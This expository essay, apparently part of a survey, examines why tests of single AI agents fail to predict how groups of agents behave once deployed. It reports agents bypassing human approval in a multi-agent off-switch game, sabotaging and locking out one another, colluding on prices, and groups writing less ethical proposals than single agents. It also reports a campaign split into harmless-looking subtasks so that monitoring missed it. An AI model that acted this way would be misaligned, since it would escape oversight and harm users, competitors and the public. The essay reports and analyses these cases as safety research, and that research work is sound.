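It follows that a group can be unsafe even if every member has passed, and that individual tests cannot rule this out.

Step 1 is hard to dispute. Garrido-Merchán's analysis showed that a test with fixed counterparties measures an agent in an environment that includes them.

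Step 2 depends on how the agents communicate, and engineers can sometimes make it false. If the budget agent can only reply "approve" or "cancel", there are 1,024 possible sequences of ten replies, and testers can try all of them on the purchasing agent. Software engineers use a more general version of this idea, called assume-guarantee reasoning. They show that one component is safe as long as its inputs meet a certain condition, then show that the other component only sends inputs that meet that condition. Agents that exchange free text can send each other almost anything, so testers cannot cover every message.

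A small example is enough to show that a group of agents can do something none of its members can do alone. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) represents what a system can do as a set of capabilities, with rules for which capabilities together produce another. Suppose one agent can read customer records but cannot send messages outside the firm, and a second can send messages but cannot read the records. Neither can leak the records alone, but they can leak them together if they can talk to each other. Spera acknowledges that the mathematics is not new and that security researchers have studied such combinations for decades.

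Something similar has already happened outside the laboratory. As Anderson recounts, Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 that a hacking group had used the company's Claude model to split an espionage campaign into subtasks that looked harmless, then had other Claude agents carry them out. Anthropic's monitoring failed because the harm was hard to see in any single subtask.

Spera also measured how often ordinary tasks depend on a combination of capabilities. In 900 records of agents using several tools, taken from public benchmarks, 42.6% contained at least one step that needed two or more things at once. This makes such combinations look common, but it does not show how often they lead to harm. (Spera works for a company that sells AI systems and has a provisional patent on the method.)

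Step 4 is the weakest because it depends on what testers know besides the test results. In Spera's model, a group is unsafe exactly when its members' combined capabilities include a set that leads to something forbidden. Testers who know each agent's capabilities and all the rules can calculate this quickly without running the group. A security team can do this for permissions such as reading records and sending messages. But nobody has a complete list of rules for everything language-model agents might achieve by talking to one another, so step 4 still holds for many kinds of harm.

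### Corrigible agents in an incorrigible group

An agent is corrigible if it lets people oversee it, correct it and switch it off. *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* (Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, 2026) shows that a group of corrigible agents may not be corrigible, even if they all want the same thing.

They start from a game that Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced in 2017. An agent can act at once, wait for a person's approval, or switch itself off. Acting is worth u, which the person knows and the agent does not, and switching off is worth 0. The person sometimes makes mistakes, and approves the action with probability

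p(u) = e^(u/β) / (e^(u/β) + 1),

where a larger β means more mistakes. Waiting is worth the average of u · p(u) over the agent's beliefs about u. The agent counts as corrigible if it expects at least as much from waiting as from acting or switching off. If its beliefs about u follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, this is true exactly when |μ| ≤ σ²/(2β). In other words, the agent waits if it is uncertain enough for the person's judgement to be worth having.

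Suppose that two agents each control an advertising campaign, and one marketing manager oversees both. All three get the same payoff, the firm's profit, but the agents have different beliefs. Each expects a profit of 0.48 if only its own campaign runs and a loss of 0.48 if only the other agent's runs. If both run, the firm splits its budget 40/60 and the profit is 0.4u₁ + 0.6u₂. With σ and β both equal to 1, an agent is corrigible when μ is between −0.5 and 0.5, so each agent is just within the range. The table shows what agent 1 and then agent 2 expects from each combination.

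| | Agent 2 acts | Agent 2 waits | Agent 2 scraps its campaign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 acts | −0.10, 0.10 | 0.41, 0.03 | 0.48, −0.48 |
| Agent 1 waits | −0.18, 0.39 | 0.39, 0.40 | 0.49, 0.01 |
| Agent 1 scraps its campaign | −0.48, 0.48 | 0.01, 0.49 | 0, 0 |

If agent 2 scraps its campaign, agent 1 expects 0.49 from waiting and 0.48 from acting, so it waits. Agent 2 likewise waits if agent 1 scraps its campaign. But if agent 2 waits, agent 1 expects more from acting, 0.41 against 0.39. Once agent 1 acts, agent 2 also expects more from acting, 0.10 against 0.03. Both acting without approval is the only equilibrium in which neither agent chooses at random, and each expects less from it than if both had waited. Each agent acts because it expects the other's campaign to lose money, and if it waited, the manager might run only that campaign.

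Whether this can happen depends on the interaction effect, which is the term c in the joint profit u₁ + u₂ + c. Agrawal and colleagues prove that when there is no interaction effect, individually corrigible agents are also corrigible as a group, however many there are. With an interaction effect of c, an agent whose partner acts will wait only if μ + c lies between −0.5 and 0.5. If μ = 0.4 and c = 0.15, the sum is 0.55, so the agent acts.

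Agrawal and colleagues call the additive case "knife-edge" because small departures from it can break the result. That description may be too pessimistic for agents with some margin. An agent with μ = 0.2 would still wait with the same c if its partner acted. The agents at risk from a small interaction effect are those that barely qualify alone, like the two in the advertising example.

The model also assumes that the agents choose at the same moment, cannot communicate and do not update their beliefs. If the agents were certain about the payoffs and the manager never made mistakes, waiting would never be worse than acting. Language-model agents may not maximise expected payoff, so the theorem shows that incentives can lead agents to bypass their overseers, but it does not predict how often real agents will do so.

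### Organisations of agents and single agents

Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), most of them at Anthropic, found a related problem in experiments with language models. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* compared single agents with groups whose members have different roles and a common goal, using 12 tasks in which a business goal conflicts with ethical conduct.

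In ten of the tasks, a consultancy must write a proposal, such as a plan to raise a regional bank's profits. Each task resembles a case in which a US federal agency took action against a real company. In the group version, managers, specialists and interns email one another and produce a single proposal. The single agent gets the same task, a list of the roles, and instructions to simulate a discussion between them. A language model then grades each proposal for business value and, on a scale from 1 to 7, for how well it follows the principles that Anthropic trains its models to follow.

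With Claude Opus 4.1, an older Anthropic model, groups wrote proposals with more business value than single agents did, but scored 2.92 points lower on ethics. Single agents refused more often, and refusals get a perfect ethics score, but the gap was still 2.27 points with all refusals removed. On a plan to increase painkiller sales, single agents averaged 5.16 for ethics and groups 3.42. In a blinded check of 74 proposals, human raters gave single agents 0.72 and groups 0.38 on a scale from 0 to 1. The automated grader's gap was larger, with scores of 0.85 and 0.42.

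The transcripts suggest two causes. Agents with narrow jobs, such as financial projections, did not consider the ethics of the whole plan, whereas an agent working alone could see all of it. Some agents did raise concerns, but others ignored their emails and then stopped writing to them. In a software task, two agents were building a news recommendation system. One wrote a strategy that maximised misinformation, and the other approved it despite having built a more balanced version itself, so having a second agent review the work does not guarantee that anyone checks the ethics.

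This gap is between a group and one agent that does the whole job. Nobody measured what each specialist would have contributed alone, so it is not quite an interaction effect as defined above. But it shows that a good result for the single agent can be a poor forecast for a group built from the same model.

Shen and colleagues then repeated the tests with the newer Opus 4.5. The table shows how far groups scored below single agents on a 0-to-1 ethics scale.

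| Task | Opus 4.1 | Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Consultancy proposals | 0.483 | 0.045 |
| Deciding which patients to treat for sepsis | 0.154 | 0.007 |
| Recommending news articles | 0.142 | 0.142 |

The newer model nearly closed the gap between single agents and groups in two settings. In the third, it improved both by the same amount, so the gap did not change. No one could have predicted this difference from the single-agent scores alone. The researchers did not find the same gap in the two OpenAI models they tested. GPT-4.1 scored low on ethics both alone and in groups, and GPT-5-mini had trouble following the email format, which makes its group results hard to interpret.

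Shen and colleagues sampled 90 consultancies with 3 to 16 agents and varied the hierarchy, the roles and who could email whom. The gap did not depend strongly on any of these, so tests of a few organisations may help forecasters predict how others built from the same model will behave.

### Conflict, collusion and hidden facts

In the experiments Anthropic published in August 2026, most of the agents had no common boss. In one experiment, three copies of a model were each told to translate the same Python program into a different language. The program ran on a shared machine, and none of the agents at first knew about the others. Anthropic watched for four hours and ran 120 episodes with each model.

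With every model, the agents quickly concluded that somebody was deliberately obstructing them and began to sabotage one another. They disabled other agents' accounts, wrote programs that repeatedly shut down competing work, and disguised their own code as a rival's. Testing one agent alone on the same translation would not have shown this behavior, because there would have been no other agents to sabotage.

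Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, two of Anthropic's older models, ended with one agent locking the others out or did not end. With Mythos 5, a newer and more capable model, 98% of runs ended in a truce. The agents explained their conflicting orders, removed the malicious code, and either asked for a person to decide or, in several episodes, held a contest between the languages and accepted the result. Some of these truces came only after one agent had won by force, so a deployer who looked only at the endings would miss the damage done earlier.

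In another experiment, three to eight agents sold goods with the same wholesale price, each trying to maximise its own profit. In the textbook version of this game, sellers undercut one another until the price is close to cost. When the agents had a private channel, they began to collude almost at once and had agreed on minimum prices by the third round. They still matched each other's prices to the penny without the channel, by watching a public board. A tester who put one of these agents among sellers with fixed prices could not have seen an agreement form, because the other sellers would not have responded. Anthropic reports no rate of collusion, so the result shows that collusion can happen easily but not how often to expect it.

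Groups can also make worse decisions than a single member would with the same information. Anthropic divided the facts about a choice, such as whom to hire, among four agents, who discussed it and then voted. The facts that all four agents had favoured the wrong option, while the facts that only one agent had pointed to the right one. Over 400 episodes per model, groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time, and groups of every other model did so between 17% and 36% of the time. A single agent with all the facts chose correctly nearly every time.

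Making agents more trusting would not be enough to fix this. In a separate test, an agent made decisions from the reports of four scripted scouts, one of which sometimes lied. The weaker models did badly because they trusted the reports too much. When the liar lied most often, their accuracy fell to around 0.62, while Mythos 5 stayed near 0.85. But an agent that has learned to distrust unusual reports may ignore the only colleague who knows the decisive fact.

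Working together does not always create a large interaction effect. Anthropic had 45 agents search 15 software projects for security flaws while sharing a forum, and compared them with agents that each searched an assigned part of the code alone. With Mythos Preview as the model, the group found 266 flaws and the separate agents found 21, but the group did over four times as much computation and searched more widely. In the parts that both searched, they used a similar amount of computation per flaw. When one agent's work hardly depends on another's, adding up individual results may predict the group's result fairly well.

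Some patterns changed between model generations. When groups of 10 to 80 agents built a game together, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 proposed hundreds of changes to the code but merged few of them. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of theirs, largely by having each agent keep to its own files. Only Sonnet 5 merged most changes while also sharing files. Truces and hidden-fact decisions also improved, at least with Mythos 5. Anthropic does not compare models on price collusion, the job queue or identical choices, so there is no evidence that newer models do better on these.

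In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were supposed to work separately coordinated an attack on the AI company Hugging Face. Anderson thinks the group probably made its members' misconduct worse, though he calls such claims somewhat speculative.

### Testing the assembled system

Because individual tests can miss so much, testers could run the whole group instead. Twenty joint runs of the purchasing and budget agents would have been enough to expose the problem, producing about four serious losses compared with the 0.4 expected from adding the individual rates.

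This reply is a good one when a single organisation controls every agent. Reid and colleagues call this singular governance, and distinguish it from federated governance, in which several organisations bring agents to a shared environment under agreed rules. Under singular governance, the organisation can test the exact group it will use, and test again before changing any member. Federated organisations could do much the same if they agreed to share their agents for testing, but each would have to trust the others not to change theirs afterwards. In an open environment, nobody can assemble the group in advance because nobody knows who will be in it.

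Developers do not yet use group tests much, even where they could. Anderson found only two cases in the documents developers publish with new models: some basic tests of group capabilities for Anthropic's Opus 5, and a simulated business competition called Vending-Bench Arena.

Testing the whole group also has limits, because the group may meet tasks that the test didn't include. *Superficial Success vs. Internal Breakdown* (Jang and Kim, 2026) studied methods that automatically design a team of agents for a given kind of question. A team that one method designed for true-or-false questions answered 72.5% of them correctly, but only 0.6% of legal questions and 0.1% of science questions. In some cases it failed because it answered "True" to multiple-choice questions.

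Other teams transferred much better. The researchers report that a team designed for legal questions scored 63.5% on those and an average of 55.8% on five other kinds. Most of this drop seems to come from harder questions, since teams designed for each of those five kinds averaged only 56.3% on their own questions. On science questions, the legal team did slightly better than the science team. However, its agents were no longer keeping to their roles, and they seem to have answered correctly because the underlying model could solve the questions without much collaboration. A group can therefore score well even when its agents have stopped working together. A firm that relies on one agent to check another needs to test the checking as well as the answers.

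Testers also cannot expect a general proof of safety. Franco and Gershenson (2026), in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, consider agents that can write and run programs. Such an agent might run one program and, if it ever finishes, run a dangerous one. The agent is safe only if the first program never finishes, and no algorithm can determine that for every program. If memory and running time have fixed limits, an algorithm can determine it, but doing so can take impractically long. Franco and Gershenson also conclude that agents which testers can prove safe separately may be unsafe together. Their impossibility result, though, applies to single agents as much as to groups. It rules out a method that works for every possible agent, but testers can still estimate how often a particular group causes harm by running it many times.

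### 42,504 groups, 210 pairs

Cost is a more ordinary obstacle. Take again a market with 20 kinds of agent and groups of five. Since the same kind can appear more than once, the number of possible groups is

C(24, 5) = 42,504,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. At 100 runs per group, testing them all would take over 4 million runs. There are only C(21, 2) = 210 possible pairs, including pairs of the same kind, and testing those would take 21,000 runs. A newcomer makes the difference even clearer. A 21st kind of agent adds 21 pairs but 10,626 groups.

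Tests of pairs are enough if interaction effects are mostly pairwise, meaning that a third agent does not change how two others affect each other. The result for a group S is then approximately

Y(S) ≈ Y(∅) + Σ over i of [Y(i) − Y(∅)] + Σ over pairs i, j of I(i, j).

For example, if the purchasing agent, the budget agent and three others each cause a serious loss in 1% of runs alone, and the only interaction effect is the 18 percentage points between the first two, the forecast for the group is 5 + 18 = 23%. A group of five contains ten pairs, and the errors in all ten measurements carry over into the forecast, so testers need more runs per pair than they would to study that pair alone. When the effects are large, the sum can exceed 100%, and testers then need a scale without an upper limit, such as log-odds.

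Effects are likely to be mostly pairwise when agents deal with one another two at a time, as a buyer and a seller usually do. They are unlikely to be pairwise when harm depends on a threshold. Suppose a job queue can handle 100 requests a second and each agent sends 30. Three agents send 90, but a fourth raises the total to 120 and the queue overflows. Tests of one, two or three agents would not reveal the problem. Anyone who knew the queue's capacity could have predicted it with simple arithmetic, so in cases like this studying the shared resource is better than testing more combinations of agents.

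Combining capabilities can cause the same problem. If a leak requires one agent to copy a file, another to decrypt it and a third to send it out, no two of them can cause it without the third. Testers could also test all 1,540 groups of three, but they would still miss a leak that needed four agents.

They can check whether the pairwise forecast is good enough by drawing some full groups at random, predicting each result and then running them. If they try 200 groups and every result falls close to its forecast, they can be 95% confident that the forecast is badly wrong for no more than about 1.5% of groups. That is reassuring if the market also forms groups at random. But 1.5% of 42,504 groups is more than 600, and somebody who can choose which agents to bring together might look for a group that the forecast gets badly wrong.

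## How other parties' responses change what was predicted

The purchasing agent lies mainly to sellers who lied first. Suppose that a year after release, many more sellers lie first than in the tests, so the agent makes false claims more often than the firm predicted. A recession may have brought in desperate sellers who would have lied to any buyer. Or sellers may have caught the agent bluffing and started lying in return.

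If sellers are lying because the agent lied to them, this is endogenous change, meaning that other parties changed the environment by responding to the deployed agent. A recession is drift from an outside cause, because it would have happened without the agent. The agent's rate of false claims rises in both cases, but if the firm switched to a more honest agent, retaliating sellers might gradually stop lying, whereas in a recession the new agent would meet just as many liars. In the notation of the first section, the mix of situations D becomes D_π, which depends on the policy π that the firm deploys. If the firm knows D for its current agent, it can forecast that agent's behaviour but not necessarily a replacement's.

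### Public forecasts that come true

In 1928, the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that any authoritative economic forecast would change what people did and so invalidate itself. He concluded that economic theory and statistics alone could not forecast the economy. The survey *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) traces the problem to him.

Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, replied that a forecast can influence people and still come true. Unlike a private forecast, a public one can affect the outcome. If publishing a forecast ŷ leads to the outcome R(ŷ), the forecast is correct when R(ŷ) = ŷ. Suppose that forecasts and outcomes both lie between 0 and 1 and that R is continuous, so that a small change in the forecast never makes the outcome jump. Then R(ŷ) − ŷ is at least zero when ŷ = 0 and at most zero when ŷ = 1, so it must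 equal zero for some ŷ from 0 to 1, and that forecast comes true if published. Herbert Simon made the same argument about election forecasts in the same year.

Suppose a trade association forecasts the share of negotiations in which buyers will bluff. A higher forecast leads more sellers to check claims, so fewer buyers bluff. If the published forecast is ŷ, the share of negotiations in which buyers bluff is R(ŷ) = 0.3 − 0.5ŷ. Buyers then bluff in 15% of negotiations if the association publishes 30%, and in 20% if it publishes 20%.

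If sellers' response to a forecast changes abruptly, there may be no forecast that comes true. Suppose instead that sellers ignore any forecast below 25% but all start checking at 25%, and that buyers bluff in 30% of negotiations when sellers don't check and 10% when they do. No forecast can then come true, because any forecast below 25% leads to a rate of 30%, and any forecast of 25% or more leads to a rate of 10%.

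Even if a correct forecast exists, the association may not be able to find it. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, points out that Grunberg and Modigliani's forecaster has to know the whole function R, including how far people will believe the forecast. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that in a model of trade under uncertainty, a statistically correct public forecast may not exist unless it uses only a very narrow class of data, even if the economy is otherwise well-behaved.

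Whether a public forecast can be correct also depends on how people respond to one another. In Palacio-Vera's own model, some people do the opposite of what they expect others to do, like drivers avoiding a road they expect to be busy. If enough people behave this way, a correct public forecast is possible whenever a correct private one is, even if the forecaster doesn't know how widely people will believe it. If everybody copies everybody else, as in a bank run, a forecast can come true because people fully believe it.

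### Lucas on changes of policy

Robert Lucas argued in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976) that the large statistical models of his day could not predict the effects of a change in government policy. Economists used past data to estimate how consumers and firms behave, then held those estimates fixed when simulating a new policy. But people act partly on their expectations, and a new policy gives them reason to change those expectations, so their behavior may no longer match the estimates.

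His best-known example is the apparent trade-off between inflation and unemployment. In his model, producers see the price of their own goods and can't tell how much of a rise is general inflation. They produce more than usual only when inflation is higher than they expected. Suppose inflation averages 2%, producers expect 2%, and each point above that raises output by half a percent. A year of 4% inflation then raises output by 1%, and a statistician who sees several such years will find a stable relationship between inflation and output. If the government holds inflation at 4% permanently, producers come to expect 4% and the extra output disappears.

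Lucas did not deny that the models forecast well over short periods. Forecasters kept adjusting them to recent data, which allowed for slow changes in behaviour whatever the cause, including outside causes such as changes in technology. He argued that this success is no evidence that the models can predict the effects of a new policy. Similarly, a firm might accurately forecast its purchasing agent's savings every month and still have no idea what a tougher agent would save.

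He allowed that people's responses can sometimes be forecast. If a policy follows a fixed rule that people understand, economists may be able to estimate how behaviour varies with the rule, but they can't do this for a series of unannounced decisions. *Rational Expectations and Policy Evaluation in Macroeconometric Models* presented a way to simulate policies while letting expectations respond, and applied it to two existing models of the US economy. By the same reasoning, sellers' responses should be easier to forecast if an agent keeps to stable, published bargaining rules than if its developer rewrites its instructions every week. The drawback for the firm is that sellers could exploit the published rules.

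### The gap between tests and deployment

Trivedi and colleagues argue that AI developers make a similar mistake when they train and test agents against a world that does not respond. They write J_train(π) for a policy's expected return under historical conditions and J_deploy(π) for its return once others have responded. The gap is

Gap(π) = J_train(π) − J_deploy(π).

Other parties are likely to respond to an agent in three ways: people change their behaviour, institutions change their rules, and other algorithms retrain. Developers can update software in days, while people and institutions may take months or years to respond, so a forecast might hold for an agent's first month on the market and fail in its second year.

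In many documented cases, people and software have changed their behaviour in response to each other. Writers who use predictive text drift towards the suggested phrases, which narrows the language that the system later learns from. Drivers can change how they drive when insurers monitor them to set premiums. Search engines and the software that tries to manipulate their rankings have been adapting to each other for decades. In simulated markets, pricing agents built on language models have settled on prices above the competitive level without being instructed to collude.

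These cases are good evidence that others adapt to deployed systems, but they are little help in estimating how large the gap between prediction and outcome will be for a language-model agent. Many involve older software such as spell-checkers and satellite navigation. The pricing agents are more relevant, but they adapted to one another in simulations. As Trivedi and colleagues report them, none of the cases includes the measurement a deployer most needs, which is a comparison of a forecast made before release with the agent's results before and after others adapted.

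In some cases, the system's performance doesn't fall. People who rely on satellite navigation form weaker mental maps, and Trivedi and colleagues count such losses of skill as signs that a system is undermining itself. But this loss doesn't make the navigation system's directions any worse, so a test of the system's accuracy could still predict its accuracy in use. The loss matters for other reasons.

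Some evidence also suggests that environments can stay fairly stable. In OpenAI's forecasting exercise, people had not changed what they wrote to ChatGPT enough to spoil the forecasts. But they had little reason to outwit a chatbot, and a seller who loses money to a bargaining agent has a much better reason to adapt.

### The self-undermining property

Trivedi and colleagues also make a stronger claim, that training an agent to do better in tests can make it do worse in deployment. Let θ stand for the adjustable settings of a policy. The policy is self-undermining at θ if the change that most rapidly improves its test performance lowers its deployed performance:

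∇J_train(θ) · ∇J_deploy(θ) < 0.

They show that this happens under the following conditions:

- The other parties choose their best response to the agent's policy.
- Their responses vary smoothly with θ.
- If the others did not respond, a change that improved test performance would improve deployed performance too.
- The others' responses reduce the agent's return.
- The responses are strong enough to outweigh the direct benefit of the change.

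The proof uses the chain rule. If θ moves in the direction that improves test performance, deployed performance changes at the rate

dJ_deploy/dθ = ∂J_deploy/∂θ + Σ over j of (∂J_deploy/∂πⱼ) · (dπⱼ/dθ).

The first term is the direct effect, with everyone else's policy held fixed, and is positive. The sum is the effect of the other parties' responses, which is negative here. If the sum is larger in magnitude than the first term, the total effect is negative.

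A bargaining agent gives a simple invented case. It pushes with strength x, from 0 to 1, and saves $10x in each negotiation unless the seller walks away. The test sellers never walk away, so the tests predict a saving of 10x. Real sellers walk away in a share w of negotiations, and w rises with the agent's strength until w = x. The average saving is then

10x(1 − w) = 10x − 10x².

| Strength x | Saving in tests | Saving in deployment | Gap |
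|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | $2.50 | $1.88 | $0.63 |
| 0.5 | $5.00 | $2.50 | $2.50 |
| 0.75 | $7.50 | $1.88 | $5.63 |
| 1 | $10.00 | $0 | $10.00 |

Full strength does best in the tests but saves nothing in deployment. The direct effect of pushing harder on the saving is 10(1 − w), or 10 − 10x, and the effect of more sellers walking away is −10x. The total is 10 − 20x, so pushing harder reduces the saving only when x is above 0.5. At lower strengths, the tests exaggerate the saving but correctly show that pushing a little harder would increase it.

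The result also depends on how strongly sellers respond. If they walk away in a share w = kx of negotiations, the total effect of pushing harder is 10 − 20kx. With k = 0.4, this stays positive up to full strength, so full strength is still the best choice, although the agent saves $6 instead of the predicted $10. One small buyer might face a low k because few sellers notice it. If hundreds of firms used the same agent, sellers would have more reason to respond and k would probably be higher.

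The proof is sound, but its conclusion follows almost directly from its conditions. If harmful responses outweigh the direct benefit, the total effect is harmful. Empirical evidence is needed to tell whether real responses are harmful and how strong they are. For example, sellers who learn that an agent always pays on time might offer it better prices, and it would then do better in deployment than in its tests. Trivedi and colleagues also expect more capable agents to provoke stronger responses, which is plausible but goes beyond what the proof establishes.

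### Is adaptation just harder to predict?

Forecasters can include the responses in their forecasts. A tester who knew that k was 1 would correctly predict a saving of zero at full strength. The tester might even estimate k from a small trial. At x = 0.2, the agent would save $1.60 per negotiation instead of $2, which would mean 20% of sellers had walked away. If walkouts rise in proportion to strength, all sellers will walk away at x = 1.

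That "if" matters because sellers might tolerate any strength up to 0.3 and then leave in large numbers, in which case the trial would find no response. Still, this is a familiar problem, in which the forecaster lacks information that more measurements might supply.

Machine-learning research on such responses gives the objection more support. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, study models whose predictions influence the outcomes they predict. For example, if a bank predicts that a borrower is likely to default and therefore charges more interest, the higher payments make default more likely. They write D(θ) for the distribution of data that results from deploying a model with parameters θ, and ℓ(z; θ) for the model's loss on a data point z. The usual practice is to retrain on the data that the last model produced:

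θₜ₊₁ = the θ that minimises the average of ℓ(z; θ) over data z from D(θₜ).

A model is performatively stable if retraining on its own data gives back the same model. Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges to a single stable point if

ε < γ/β.

The three quantities are:

- ε, the sensitivity of the population. If the parameters move by a distance d, the distribution of data moves by at most εd. The distance between two distributions is the least average distance that probability has to travel to turn one into the other.
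- β, the smoothness of the loss. If a data point moves by a distance d, the gradient of the loss with respect to the parameters changes by at most βd.
- γ, the curvature of the loss. The loss must curve upwards in θ at least as steeply as (γ/2)θ² does, so that moving away from the best parameters always has a definite cost.

Each round of retraining multiplies the distance to the stable point by at most εβ/γ. When the condition holds, this factor is below 1, so the distance shrinks towards zero.

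As a simple case, suppose the trade association publishes last quarter's actual rate of bluffing as its next forecast. This amounts to retraining with the squared loss (y − θ)², for which β and γ are both 2, so forecasts converge if ε is below 1. Here ε is the steepness of R, which is 0.5 when R(ŷ) = 0.3 − 0.5ŷ. If sellers reacted more strongly and R(ŷ) were 0.5 − 1.5ŷ (or zero where this is negative), ε would be 1.5.

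| Quarter | Forecast when ε = 0.5 | Forecast when ε = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 15% | 5% |
| 3 | 22.5% | 42.5% |
| 4 | 18.8% | 0% |
| 5 | 20.6% | 50% |
| 6 | 19.7% | 0% |

A forecast of 20% would come true in both markets. Retraining reaches that forecast when the response is mild, but when the response is strong, the forecasts end up alternating between 0% and 50%. Perdomo and colleagues show that retraining can fail to converge if any one of the theorem's assumptions is dropped.

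A later paper, *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026), uses a weaker definition of stability that a random mixture of models can meet. In the earlier example, the association had no correct forecast because all the sellers start checking at a forecast of 25%. It could instead publish 24.9% with probability 3/4 and 25% otherwise. Buyers would bluff in 30% of negotiations after the lower forecast and 10% after the higher one, so the average rate would be 25%. The mixture is approximately stable because no fixed forecast would fit the resulting data much better. But each forecast would still be wrong by about 5 or 15 percentage points. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) gives a method for finding stable points that doesn't assume the population responds continuously and needs exponentially fewer deployments than earlier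 work.

### Stable does not mean good

Suppose the firm with the bargaining agent retrains it on data from the market. The firm measures the share of sellers who walk away, w, treats it as fixed, and picks the strength x with the highest saving, 10x(1 − w). If any sellers stay, that is full strength. But at full strength all the sellers leave, so w becomes 1. The formula then gives a saving of zero at every strength, and the firm has no reason to change. Full strength is therefore a stable point, and the firm can correctly forecast a saving of zero. It would learn that half strength saves $2.50 only if it pushed less and waited for sellers to come back.

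Perdomo and colleagues prove that stable models are close to the best ones if the loss curves enough (γ) and the population is not too sensitive (ε). The distance between them is at most 2Lε/γ, where L limits how fast the loss changes with the data. The guarantee does not cover the bargaining agent, because its saving is linear in x, so γ is zero. They suggest adding a quadratic penalty as one remedy. If the firm maximises 10x(1 − w) − 10x² each time it retrains, the strength x settles at one third, which saves $2.22.

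These theorems are less useful before a release than after it. Each round of retraining requires another deployment, so a developer can't use the procedure to forecast a first release. The basic theory also assumes that the same model always produces the same data, which rules out sellers who hold grudges. The losses of large neural networks generally don't meet the curvature condition, and nobody has measured ε for the parts market. If the conditions roughly hold, though, the disturbance after a release dies down, and recent data become a good guide to the current agent again.

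Hardt and Mendler-Dünner list earlier extensions of performative prediction to several strategic parties and to decisions over time, the two features that Trivedi and colleagues say take their setting beyond it. One extension allows a population to respond to several competing decision-makers. Another covers reinforcement learning in an environment whose transition rule depends on the deployed policy. Retraining still converges in these models under suitable conditions, so a system can still settle down when it involves decisions over time or several parties.

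Developers can also create a feedback loop by training new language models on text that older ones wrote. Repeating this can make models lose rarer parts of the original data. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) cites findings that adding real data can stabilise the loop, and reports similar results of its own. Firms that retrain bargaining agents on negotiations with other agents might therefore want to keep some human negotiations in the data.

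### Does reflexivity make prediction impossible?

Trivedi and colleagues reject the view that adaptation is only a harder prediction problem. One of their premises is reflexivity, the idea that predicting people can change what they do, because they may respond to the prediction itself. (They also argue that novelty puts a limit on prediction, which a later section takes up.)

Grunberg and Modigliani showed that a forecast can change people's behaviour and still be right, as the trade association's forecast of 20% was, so reflexivity alone doesn't prove that prediction is impossible. Reflexivity can make a correct public forecast impossible in particular cases, such as when sellers all react at a threshold. More often, the forecaster needs to know how people will respond, which may be very hard to find out.

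A forecast can also become wrong because other parties see it and respond to it. A developer can prevent this by keeping its predictions about an agent private. Sellers will still respond to what the agent does, but not to the forecast. This protection weakens if the agent predicts what each seller will do and acts on it, because its offers then reveal something about its predictions. Sellers may start to model how the agent predicts their behavior, and the agent may model that in turn. Any practical forecast has to stop this regress somewhere, as Trivedi and colleagues point out.

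They offer financial markets as evidence that more capability won't solve the problem. Decades of increasingly sophisticated modelling have not produced reliable long-range forecasts, because traders who find a pattern exploit it until it disappears. This is strong evidence that prediction is hard in markets where many well-funded rivals profit from making each other's predictions fail. But predicting that easy profits will disappear is itself a forecast of what happens after people adapt. Someone studying the parts market could similarly predict that bluffing will pay less once sellers notice it, without knowing which sellers will start checking first.

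They also cite language models that retaliate too harshly or fail to coordinate in repeated games, and argue that if scale were enough, such failures should diminish as models become more capable. Some have diminished. In Anthropic's translation experiment, for example, the more capable Mythos 5 nearly always reached a truce, unlike two older models. This result weakens the argument from earlier failures, but it doesn't show that Mythos 5 could forecast how a market would respond to it.

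Neither side has measured how strongly real counterparties respond to language-model agents, and the response could vary by market. Tests with fixed sellers are still useful. In the bargaining example, they show that the agent saves $10x when a seller stays, so its average saving is $10x(1 − w) if a share w of sellers walk out. To complete the forecast, testers need only learn how w depends on x, which requires sellers who are free to leave.

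## Agents that predict one another, and games with several stable outcomes

A seller who can walk out will try to predict how hard the purchasing agent intends to push, while the agent tries to predict when the seller will leave. Each prediction depends on the other. To forecast what the pair will do, a tester has to model both of them, including what each expects of the other, so if the two can't predict each other, the tester may not be able to predict them either.

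Suppose a seller ships either sound parts or faulty ones, and the agent either inspects a delivery or accepts it unseen. The agent wants to inspect exactly when the parts are faulty, while the seller wants to ship faulty parts exactly when the agent doesn't inspect. Game theorists study a simpler form of this conflict called matching pennies. Two players each show heads or tails, and one wins if the coins match, the other if they differ. Either player can exploit any habit it spots in the other, so the only equilibrium is for both to choose at random, showing each side half the time.

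### A grain of truth

*Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium* (Kalai and Lehrer, 1993) is the classic proof that players can learn to predict one another under certain conditions. The players repeat a game forever, starting with beliefs about one another's strategies and updating them by Bayes' rule. If each player's beliefs contain a "grain of truth", meaning some positive probability on the strategies the others actually use, every player learns to forecast the play accurately. If the players also choose what is best for them given their beliefs, they end up playing almost as they would in a Nash equilibrium.

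A short calculation shows why a very small grain is enough. Suppose the purchasing agent gives weight w to the seller's true policy. Let P(h) be the true probability of a history h of deliveries, and B(h) the probability that the agent's beliefs gave it. The true policy makes up a share w of those beliefs, so B(h) ≥ w · P(h), and therefore

ln( P(h) / B(h) ) ≤ ln(1/w),

however long the history is. The left side is the agent's total penalty for inaccurate forecasts if we score them by log-likelihood. Each forecast that is off by d adds at least 2d² on average. If w is 0.01, the total can't exceed 4.6 on average, and a forecast that is off by 20 percentage points costs at least 0.08. The agent can therefore expect to make at most about 58 forecasts that bad, even if the two trade for ever. With a weight of one in a million, the limit rises only to about 173.

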